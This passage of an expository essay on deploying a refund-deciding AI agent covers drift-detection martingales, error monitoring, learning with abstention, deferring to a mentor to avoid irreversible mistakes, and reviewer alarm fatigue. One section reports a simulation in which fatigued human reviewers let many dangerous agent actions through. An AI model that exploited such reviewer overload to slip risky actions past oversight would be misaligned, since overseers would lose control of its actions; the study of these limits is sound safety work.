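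If each answer's test wrongly excludes 5% of its own cases, up to 5% of ordinary requests, or 500 a week, could get an empty set. Lowering that error rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 past cases for each answer. Since only 10% of requests should be refused, the company would need about 10,000 labelled requests to get enough refusal cases.

### Betting against exchangeability

Bates and colleagues show that combining many of these p-values into a single test of the whole stream can produce too many false alarms, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few strange cases, every new case looks a little stranger than it should. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a standard way of combining p-values that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

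Conformal test martingales avoid this by ranking each new case among all the cases so far, including itself, and breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, the order of the first nine cases doesn't help predict where the tenth will rank. The resulting p-values are therefore independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) test whether the p-values behave this way by betting that they don't.

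Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes everything on each case. Each bet multiplies the capital by 5 if the p-value is at most 0.1, and by 5/9 otherwise. Under exchangeability the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the capital still grows large, that is evidence against exchangeability.

The company could raise an alarm when the capital reaches $100. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1%, however long the betting continues. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $100. If the chance of reaching it were more than 1%, the average capital would rise above $1, which is impossible with fair bets.

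The alarm sounds sooner when more of the new cases are strange, meaning that their p-values are at most 0.1. If all of them are strange, the capital reaches $125 after three cases. If half are, each pair of one strange and one ordinary case multiplies the capital by 25/9, or about 2.8, so it passes $100 after about ten cases.

Now suppose that novel requests start to make up 1 in 1,000 requests, and all of them are strange. The share of p-values at or below 0.1 rises from 10% to 10.09%. The capital still shrinks by about 31% per case in the long run, and the limit on its chance of ever reaching $100 rises only from 1% to about 1.04%. If the company has always received novel requests at this rate, the stream is exchangeable and there is no change to detect.

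### Why one unforeseen event doesn't raise the alarm

A single novel request multiplies the capital by 5, and three ordinary requests are usually enough to wipe out the gain. A bolder bet that multiplies the capital by 100 when p is at most 0.01 can raise the alarm after one case, but the bettor loses everything the first time p is above 0.01.

The bettor could instead divide the dollar equally among the week's 10,000 requests. Each stake would be a hundredth of a cent, and turning that into $100 requires a p-value of one in a million. To get a p-value that small, the company would need about a million earlier requests. So an alarm that is almost never false can't go off after a single strange case unless the company has an enormous record of ordinary ones.

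For an event that happens once, the company has to rely on testing each request individually and accept that it will refer some ordinary requests every week. Monitoring the stream can detect a change across many requests, but only after the agent has decided some of them.

### How long detection takes

Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to predict the quality of white wines, then switching the stream to red wines. The median delay before an alarm ranged from 27 to about 720 wines, depending mainly on how they measured strangeness. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the delay was 70 wines when they used the signed prediction error and 222 when they ignored the sign. Distance from the nearest training example gave the fastest alarms, at 27 to 29 wines, and needed no quality ratings. But it also responds to harmless changes, like the detectors in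 Lee's supply-chain study, which fired on every task.

In the wine test, the change came after only 1,000 ordinary cases. A later change is harder to detect because the bettor keeps losing money until it comes. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million ordinary cases was 10 to the power −1,720. They therefore also measured how much the capital had grown since each earlier point, as if the bettor had started afresh there. This method no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time until one. With a threshold of one million, the refund company could expect a false alarm about once in 100 weeks. The timing varies widely, though. In the simulations, a quarter of false alarms came within 320,000 cases, or 32 weeks.

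Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the original method can be very slow. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a change after 100,000 cases would go unnoticed for at least about 9,000 more. The restarts used by Vovk and colleagues can also be slow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method opens a separate bet at every case and adds up the results. If the stakes add up to at most $1, the method still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In a simulation with a late change, it raised the alarm about 350 times sooner than the original method.

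When the stakes are $1 each, the method is guaranteed to run for at least γ cases on average before a false alarm, and its detection delay is roughly ln γ / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each new case provides for the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for late changes, no method with the same guarantee can have a substantially shorter delay.

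By this formula, rare novelty is hard to detect even with a good measure of strangeness. Suppose 10 novel requests a week start to arrive, all among the strangest 0.1% of requests. That group's share of requests then doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the monitor records only whether each request is in the group, D is about 0.000386. With γ at one million, the delay is about 36,000 requests, or more than three weeks. By then the agent has acted on 36 novel requests, at a cost of $72,000. Referring every request in the group to staff would catch all the novel ones from the first day, for about $100 a week.

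### Monitoring harm instead of change

A shoe sale changes the stream but may not make the agent less accurate, and stopping the agent for it would waste money. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the error rate itself:

1. Compute an upper bound on the error rate from the calibration data.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
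3. As labels arrive, update a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because the company checks it repeatedly. An ordinary test is valid only for a single check. If the company ran an independent test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that even a popular detector with a guarantee for each window of data has no guarantee for the whole stream.

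Recent measurements suggest false alarms are a serious problem in practice. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the credit-scoring index that Lee also used raised false alarms on nearly all 30 days when each batch held fewer than 200 cases. Correcting other detectors for repeated testing reduced their false alarms but made them less sensitive to real changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored language models that grade the output of other systems. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method based on betting did so on 3% and still detected 97% of the real changes in the first dataset and 83–100% in the second.

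Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on distorted images. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the only distortion of handwritten digits that consistently raised the alarm was a shift in the digit's position, which people can still read easily. Only the heaviest fog added to photographs consistently reduced the coverage of prediction sets by more than 5 percentage points.

The tolerance also makes the test miss rare disasters, because novel requests can add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, far less than any tolerance a company would choose. Averaging over the whole period since deployment delays detection further. If the error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 12%, the average doesn't pass 7% for another 50 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time, which again guarantees only a minimum average time to a false alarm. *Sequential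 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is still longer for smaller increases.

### Adapting to mild shifts and diagnosing severe ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the betting method but computes p-values by weighting past cases by how common such inputs have become, as in the correction for covariate shift. The bettor then wins only if the weights are wrong or the right answers to given inputs have changed. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone and determines when the weighting starts.

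The two martingales together help identify the cause of a change. During a shoe sale, the input martingale should raise an alarm but the weighted one should not, so the agent can carry on. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for weighting to correct. After the return period changes, only the weighted martingale should raise an alarm, which suggests that a rule has changed.

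On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that slightly increased the coverage of ordinary prediction sets. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one didn't. They then changed the relation between inputs and answers on three datasets and compared the detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, set to zero tolerance.

| Guarantee | Delay with weighted betting | Delay when tracking errors |
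|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 116–190 cases | 537–803 cases |
| At least 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm | 102–156 cases | 111–193 cases |

The large advantage in the first row mostly disappears in the second. A company that can accept occasional false alarms therefore loses little by tracking errors directly, although that method takes more computation.

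Earlier versions of *WATCH* omitted a necessary condition from the theory: each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Without this condition, the weighted p-values may not be independent, and the limit on false alarms can fail. The covariate-shift test used in the experiments meets the condition. The limit on false alarms also assumes correct weights, but in practice engineers estimate them.

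### When labels are late or missing

Tracking errors requires labels, and the refund company may wait months for them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays in a simulation lasting about five weeks. With immediate labels, the monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When labels were a week late, the alarm came several steps later, and when they were a month late, there was no alarm. Tests on the most important inputs detected no shift.

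*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. The method uses labelled data from before deployment to choose a cutoff for predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors. It then tracks how many new cases fall above the cutoff. On artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from other American states and years, it detected 48%, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the shift.

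The limit on false alarms assumes that cases wrongly placed above the cutoff don't become more common, which the company can't check without labels. Missed changes are a bigger worry, because the second model uses only the inputs and so can't detect a change in the rule relating inputs to answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that estimates based on a model's confidence typically overstate its performance when that rule changes.

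A small number of true labels removes the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model label most of the new cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

error rate by the model's labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by the model's labels) on the labelled cases.

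A poor labelling model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average. In the experiments, one case in 16 had a true label. On images that became gradually noisier, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a method without labels never raised one. On questions to a language model, the error rate passed its limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. These gains are modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 1% in the betting example.

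Checking one refund request in 16 would cost the company about $3,100 a week. That is a reasonable price for detecting a changed rule that could cost $200,000 a week, but random checks would find a novel request only about once every 11 days.

### Between the alarm and the repair

An alarm doesn't determine what to do next. The software package described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) leaves the response outside the monitor by design. Finding the cause can take time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a change in the inputs doesn't by itself reveal its source, and that engineers have to work out which repair would recover the most performance. In the meantime, requests keep arriving and the old threshold no longer has a valid certificate.

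A stricter threshold fails in the worst cases, such as when the return period changes and the agent remains as confident as before about payments it now gets wrong. A better default is to send every request to staff, or only those in the affected group if the company can identify one. Sending every request costs about $7,000 a day, compared with almost $29,000 a day in wrong payments. If staff can't handle the extra work, the agent can at least hold back payments, which are hard to reverse, and let customers wait.

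Sending every case to staff also provides the data needed to fix the agent. If the agent keeps making decisions without carrying them out, the company gets about 1,400 new labelled cases in one day, which it can use to measure the agent's errors and set a new threshold. These labels are useful only if staff already apply the new rule.

The new threshold should be set using cases from after the change. Vovk and colleagues suggest finding them by running a martingale backwards from the most recent case until it detects a difference. If the company also replaces the model, it needs scores from the new model. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), the target was to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. After a switch to a smaller language model, a threshold based on fresh data gave a miss rate of 8.9%, while one based on the old model's scores gave 15.4%.

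The monitor must also restart, with new capital and new cases for comparison. An agent that keeps updating itself is harder to monitor because the monitor uses scores produced by the model it is monitoring, a further difficulty that *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines. If the model changes from one case to the next, its scores may stop being exchangeable even when the requests haven't changed. The company can avoid this by computing the scores with a frozen copy of the model, but that copy can't reveal errors introduced by the updates, so someone still has to check a sample of the agent's actual decisions.

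## What can be promised when new cases follow no known distribution

After an alarm, the company can reset its threshold using cases from after the change, but it has none when the first novel request arrives. Some theorems provide guarantees even then, for new cases of any kind, in any order, sometimes chosen by an adversary. But most of them assume that the right answers follow a fixed rule from a known class of candidates.

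### Never being wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets the strictest standard. A learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which is correct. For each case, it must either give the right answer or output "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it receives the right answer. A single mistake fails the whole run, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound, whichever cases arrive. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes that this standard assigns an infinite loss to mistakes and a finite loss to abstaining.

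If the class is finite, a simple algorithm meets the standard. It keeps every candidate that fits the answers received so far. If all of them give the same answer for a new case, that answer must be right. If their answers differ, the algorithm requests the correct one, which eliminates at least one candidate. With N candidates, it therefore makes at most N − 1 requests.

How many questions the refund agent must ask depends on how much one answer reveals about other cases. Suppose it knows that the company pays claims up to some amount and refuses larger ones, but doesn't know the amount. Once staff have approved a claim for $80 and refused one for $200, the agent can safely decide any claim that isn't between those amounts. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, show that such an agent asks few questions if the claims arrive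 in random order. The nth claim falls in the gap only if, among the first n, it is the largest that deserves payment or the smallest that deserves refusal. The chance of that is at most 2/n. Adding these chances for 1,000 claims of different amounts gives an expected total of at most about 14 questions.

If the claims arrive in a bad order, the agent may have to ask about all 1,000. Suppose the cut-off is above $1,000 and the claims arrive as $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each one is then larger than any that staff have approved. A steady rise in the size of claims is enough to cause this, even without an adversary.

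Suppose the agent can take 1,000 unrelated types of action, exactly one of which is disastrous. Learning that one type is safe reveals almost nothing about the others, so the agent has to ask the first time each type comes up. In the worst case, the disastrous type comes last, and the agent asks 999 questions before it can identify that type by elimination.

The agent needs even more questions when the answers are partly random. Suppose it has to estimate what share of parcel disputes deserve payment, and each question reveals the right answer to only one dispute. By the bound that Li and colleagues give, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 questions.

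### Allowing a few mistakes

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show how many fewer questions a learner needs if it may be wrong once or twice. With 1,000 candidate rules and one permitted mistake, the learner gives the majority answer of the remaining candidates if fewer than 32 disagree, and otherwise asks. Each question eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the learner asks at most 31 before its first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 31 candidates, which the never-wrong algorithm can narrow to one with at most 30 more questions. A refined version needs only about 45 questions in total. The table adds the refund company's prices.

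| Mistakes allowed | Questions in the worst case | Worst-case cost at $100 a mistake | Worst-case cost at $2,000 a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | $4,995 | $4,995 |
| 1 | about 45 | $325 | $2,225 |
| 2 | 30 | $350 | $4,150 |
| 10 | 0 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Never being wrong is the most expensive policy in the third column, and at $2,000 a mistake it still costs more than twice as much as allowing one mistake. With 1,000 action types, an agent that may be wrong once can treat every action as safe until the disaster happens, then avoid that type. It asks no questions and loses $2,000, while an agent that must never be wrong can spend up to $4,995 on questions. The never-wrong standard makes sense only where one mistake costs far more than $2,000, or where nobody gets the chance to learn from it.

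For some classes, an agent can avoid all mistakes only by asking about every new case. Suppose the company refuses claims in one unknown band of amounts and pays all others. Until a refused claim turns up, any new amount might lie in the band, so the agent has to ask about it. Goel and colleagues suggest looking at the nearest known amounts on either side. If both got the same answer, the agent gives that answer, and otherwise it asks. With a single band, this agent makes at most one mistake, and if the amounts arrive in random order, the number of questions it asks grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

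### Looking at the new cases before answering

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use another source of information, which is the new cases themselves without their right answers. The agent receives labelled old requests and a whole batch of new ones before it decides any of the batch. Their algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Find a rule in the class that fits all the old requests.
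2. Search for another rule that also fits all the old requests but disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and search again among the remaining requests.
4. When the search finds no such rule, answer the remaining requests with the first rule.

The true rule also fits all the old requests. If it disagreed with the first rule on more than a share ε of the new ones, the search could not have stopped. The agent therefore gives wrong answers to at most a share ε of the batch, even if an adversary who knew the first rule chose the new requests. The algorithm never abstains on an old request, so it rarely abstains on new requests of the same kind. It can't limit abstentions on the whole batch, because all the new requests might be unlike the old ones.

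The size of these error rates depends on the VC dimension of the class, written d. This is the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign every possible combination of answers. Cut-offs on amounts have d = 1, because no cut-off pays the larger of two claims and refuses the smaller. With n old requests, n new ones and a failure probability of δ, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the errors and the needless abstentions each stay below

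√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For a cut-off, 10,000 old requests, 10,000 new ones and 90% confidence, the bound is 5.4%. The ten novel requests make up only 0.1% of the batch, so the agent could get all of them wrong and still meet the bound. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as many requests, and for some classes no method can improve on this square-root rate.

The guarantee matters more when novel cases arrive in large numbers. An adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times, and an abstention rule fixed in advance will let it through each time. An experiment with a classifier of eight handwritten lower-case letters demonstrated this. Half the test images were ordinary letters, and half were near-copies of a few images that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier, had an error rate of 76.8% on this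 test, compared with 0.8% when the second half consisted of capital letters. A simpler method, which trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and abstained on images that were clearly new, could keep both errors and needless abstentions low on each test.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, stress that this kind of guarantee requires both the unlabelled new cases and the right to abstain. They also study how much computing time it takes to achieve. Their algorithm separates the requests the first rule would pay from those it would refuse, then looks within each group for new requests that are clearly distinguishable from old ones. Even so, some very simple rules may take too long to learn with this guarantee, such as a rule that pays only if every condition on an unknown list holds (for example, the receipt is attached and the item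 is unworn). An efficient method for such rules would also solve a problem in learning theory that had long been open when they wrote.

### Novel cases mixed into an ordinary stream

A refund company usually has to decide each request as it arrives. Goel and colleagues model this as a stream in which ordinary requests come independently from one distribution and an adversary inserts any number of others. All the right answers follow one rule from the class. The learner sees the right answer after each request but never finds out which requests the adversary inserted. Its score counts mistakes on all requests but abstentions only on ordinary ones.

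A learner can do very well if it knows the distribution of ordinary requests. The best method so far, from *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), measures how much the remaining candidate rules disagree about ordinary requests. For each new request, it calculates how much of this disagreement would remain under each of the two possible answers if that answer were correct. If more than three quarters would remain in both cases, the learner abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more disagreement, so that a mistake removes at least a quarter of it.

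For T requests, the number starts at no more than (1 + T)^d and can't fall below 1, so the learner makes at most d × ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes. On average, it abstains on at most two ordinary requests. With d = 1, the limit is 32 mistakes in the first 10,000 requests and 45 in a year of 520,000. This limit is useless to the refund company in the first week, when only ten requests are novel. Over the year, about 520 are novel, and the agent can get at most 45 of them wrong.

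Few companies know the exact distribution of their ordinary requests. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that without this knowledge, the total of mistakes and needless abstentions must grow at least as fast as the square root of T, even for some classes with d = 1. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in 100 blocks of 100. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic and an adversary inserted the rest, but the learner cannot tell which block is ordinary. In each block, one kind of request in 100 needs an unusual answer, and earlier blocks give no clue to which. Until that kind turns up, answering carries roughly a 1% chance of a mistake, and abstaining carries a 1% chance of being needless because the request belongs to the ordinary block. Whatever the learner does, its mistakes and needless abstentions over the 10,000 requests total on the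 order of 100.

Blanchard and colleagues show that this is also roughly the best a learner can do if the adversary must choose the insertions in advance. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with d = 1 can make 100 mistakes and abstain needlessly 100 times in 10,000 requests, or make 10 mistakes and abstain needlessly 1,000 times. Fraudsters who adapt to the agent's decisions are harder to handle, and the researchers prove similar bounds against them only for classes with more structure.

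These theorems require the learner to see the right answer at least after every case it decides itself. That is realistic in Blanchard and colleagues' example, a computer processor that guesses which branch of a program comes next, because the program soon reveals the right branch. It doesn't suit the refund company, because the refund agent can count on seeing the right answer only when it asks staff.

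### Whether novelty itself can be learned

The company might instead try to build a reliable novelty detector from ordinary requests alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if a detector given enough ordinary cases can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions that the assumptions allow.

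When ordinary and novel cases can look identical, no detector can separate them without error. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no novel case looks identical to an ordinary one. After any finite sample, an input close to familiar ones might be novel or might be an ordinary case not yet seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that, in one setting where the two distributions do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the class of detectors contains nearly every possible function.

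Stronger assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A gap of known size separates ordinary from novel cases | Yes |
| The density of ordinary cases, or of novel ones, changes smoothly at a limited rate | Yes |
| Ordinary cases fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, with two or more features |
| Ordinary cases fill a convex region and have a probability density | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many cases it takes |

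When there is a gap or a smooth density, engineers can only say in advance how many ordinary cases they need if those cases lie within a region of known size.

The gap allows a simple detector that accepts an input only if it lies closer to some known ordinary case than the width of the gap, and flags everything else. This detector never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as ordinary cases accumulate. But it works only if the features used to measure distance separate novel cases from ordinary ones. If the company records the number of orders in each message, the reseller's forty orders are far from the usual single order. If it records only the value of each item and the age of the purchase, the reseller's message may lie among the ordinary requests, leaving no gap.

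### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can learn from a disaster only if it survives. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that most algorithms in effect try every behaviour to see what works. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls an irreversible situation a "trap". Suppose an agent must choose between two untested commands, one of which permanently deletes the company's payment records. If nothing indicates which one, either choice is ruinous in one of two possible worlds.

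An agent that falls into a trap loses reward at every later step, so its regret, the shortfall against a good policy, grows in proportion to the length of the run. A guarantee of sublinear regret, meaning the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, therefore implies that falling into a trap becomes very unlikely. Without further help, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in environments that may contain traps. Several papers provide that help in the form of a mentor.

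*Avoiding Catastrophe* measures success by the chance of getting through all rounds without a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's chance. Without further assumptions, an agent must keep asking the mentor about a fixed share of all rounds or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This no longer holds if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class simple enough to learn, and if the mentor's choice in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the situations. The agent can then ask only when it is about to do something the mentor has not done in any nearby situation.

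In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and the number of possible situations is infinite. The agent's total regret and number of questions both grow sublinearly with time, so it asks less and less often. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can perform well and gradually stop needing help in an unfamiliar environment of unlimited size, where mistakes are serious and nobody can restart the run.

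An agent that relies on similarity can need many more answers from its mentor as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the mentor's answer is a safe guide only to situations that differ by at most 0.1 in each feature. Covering every possible situation takes 5 answers with one feature, 125 with three and almost 10 million with ten. The agent can avoid most of these questions if its cases cluster in a small region, but novel cases fall outside that region.

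*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* relies on a finite set of candidate environments instead of distance. It assumes that one candidate is the true environment and that each has finitely many states. An observation in one state can therefore rule out a whole candidate and inform decisions in every other state. The agent hands a decision to a mentor when acting alone might be ruinous under a candidate it has not yet ruled out. The mentor must know enough never to enter a trap and must choose the best action at least some of the time.

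*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the plan with the best worst case. One of these models may match all the agent's experience so far but predict that an event that has never happened would be followed by the lowest possible reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore avoids causing the event, even if its designers never thought of it. The agent can also defer to a mentor. Anything the mentor does becomes a precedent, so the mentor has to avoid dangerous events but doesn't need to know which events are dangerous. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

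In this result, similarity depends on the models, which determine what counts as the same event. Paying the reseller has thousands of precedents if the models group all refunds together, but none if they separate claims by the number of orders. In the second case, the agent leaves the decision to the mentor.

### When the true rule is missing from the class

Most of these promises fail if the class of candidates doesn't contain the true rule. Suppose the engineers assume that refunds depend only on whether the amount is below a cut-off, but the company also refuses claims made after 60 days. Staff have approved an $80 claim, so every candidate rule allows a $40 claim made on day 90. The never-wrong agent therefore pays it without asking, and never receives the answer that would expose the error. The same thing happens if the class contains the true rule at first and the company later changes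 that rule.

Li and colleagues left this as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (KWIK stands for "knows what it knows") relaxes the assumption by allowing rules that are only approximately right. Goldwasser and colleagues show, however, that if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of both old and new cases, no method can guarantee that errors on new cases and abstentions on old ones both stay below about 3.5%.

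Engineers can make the class larger, but the agent then has to ask more questions. If the class contains every possible rule, the agent can't be confidently wrong about an unseen input, because some candidate always disagrees. But it must ask about each distinct input once. For requests described by ten yes-or-no features, that is at most 1,024 questions, but for thirty features the maximum is more than a billion. To keep the number of questions practical, engineers have to exclude some rules in advance, and the correct rule for a novel request may be among them.

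### What the mentor must get right, and how fast

The never-wrong algorithm also depends on every answer it receives being correct. If staff wrongly refuse one claim, the algorithm permanently eliminates the true cut-off. If staff are right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that all 14 answers in the random-order example are correct, but a less than 1 in 20,000 chance that all 999 answers about action types are. Asking several people about each case reduces the risk, but only if they don't all make the same mistake.

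The theorems about irreversible mistakes depend even more on the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe* compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would pay the reseller, the agent can meet the standard by paying too. The pessimistic agent treats anything the mentor does as a precedent, even a disaster. These results can therefore make an agent cautious only if its mentor is.

Finally, the theorems account for the number of questions but not the time people take to answer them. They assume that the mentor's decision arrives before anything else happens. That is reasonable for refunds, since a customer can wait a day while staff review a claim. Goel and colleagues mention a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather, which works only if the driver can take over in time.

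The questions also tend to come in bursts. In the random-order example, the agent asks on average about nine of its 14 questions during the first 100 of the 1,000 claims. After the company changes its rules and the engineers restart the agent with no known answers, most of the questions again come early, when staff may also be least sure how to apply the new rules.

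## Deciding how often to ask, given missed cases and alarm fatigue

The theorems in the previous section assume a mentor who answers every question equally carefully. But staff at the refund company have limited attention, so each question the agent asks may leave less for the others.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the invented company has a novelty detector that flags 90% of novel requests and 5% of ordinary ones for staff to check. In a week with 10 novel requests and 9,990 ordinary ones, it flags 9 novel requests and about 500 ordinary ones. Only one flag in 57 is correct, because ordinary requests are so much more common. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,100 ordinary requests. Outlier p-values can enforce such a limit, but the detector would then probably catch fewer novel requests.

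If staff recognised every novel request they checked, reviewing the 509 flags would cost about $2,500 and prevent $18,000 in losses. A stricter detector, which catches 70% of novel requests and flags 1% of ordinary ones, would save less. But it would save more if staff became much less attentive as flags increased. Suppose they recognise 90% of the novel requests they check when they get about 100 flags a week, but only 30% when they get about 500. When they don't recognise one, they approve whatever the agent proposed.

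| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a week | 509 | 107 |
| Novel requests among them | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly saving if staff recognise all of them | $15,500 | $13,500 |
| Share that staff actually recognise | 30% | 90% |
| Novel requests stopped | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Actual weekly saving | $2,900 | $12,100 |

### The best number of flags

To find the best threshold, we can rank the week's requests from most to least suspicious and decide whether staff should check one more. Let H be the expected number of novel requests among those already flagged, and a the share of them that staff recognise. Let p be the probability that the next request is novel, and d the amount by which one more flag lowers a. If acting on a novel request costs L and a check costs c, the extra flag is worthwhile when

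p × a × L > c + H × d × L.

The left side is the loss staff can expect to prevent on the new request. The right side is the fee for the check plus the expected loss from earlier flags that staff miss because of the added load. If staff never miss anything, a is 1 and d is 0, and the condition reduces to the cost rule without attention limits, which flags any request with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being novel.

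Suppose recognition falls in a straight line between the two invented points, by 60 percentage points over 400 flags, so that d is 0.0015. With 107 flags, 7 of them for novel requests, one more flag costs 7 × 0.0015 × $2,000 = $21 in lost attention, plus the $5 fee. The next request is then worth flagging only if its chance of being novel is at least about 1 in 70. Moving to the sensitive detector adds about 400 flags, of which only 2, or 1 in 200, are for novel requests. That rate would be high enough to justify the $5 fee alone, but it is well below the 1 in 70 needed when lost attention is included.

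The condition compares only neighbouring thresholds, so it can hold at more than one. Once recognition has fallen as low as it will go, further flags can't reduce it and can look worthwhile again. The company should therefore also compare the total savings, as in the table. It should count every question the same staff receive, including those about ambiguous requests. An agent that asked as often as KnowNo, which needed help in 92% of its hardware trials, would leave staff little attention for novel requests.

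*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off for an agent that runs commands on a computer. A language model scored 125 proposed actions for risk, and a simulated reviewer checked those above a threshold. In one version, the reviewer was perfect for the first 25 checks, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further check, down to a floor of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. When fatigue began after 50 checks instead of 25, the best policy sent 72%. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, so they can't show whether real reviewers tire this way. About two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with 1 request in 1,000 at the refund company, where the best share to send would be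 far lower.

### Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospitals have long experience of this problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days. They counted 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

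Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. One death can't show how often this happens. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a team that filmed 551 hours of care for 100 patients at a children's hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or 1 in 235, required action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes.

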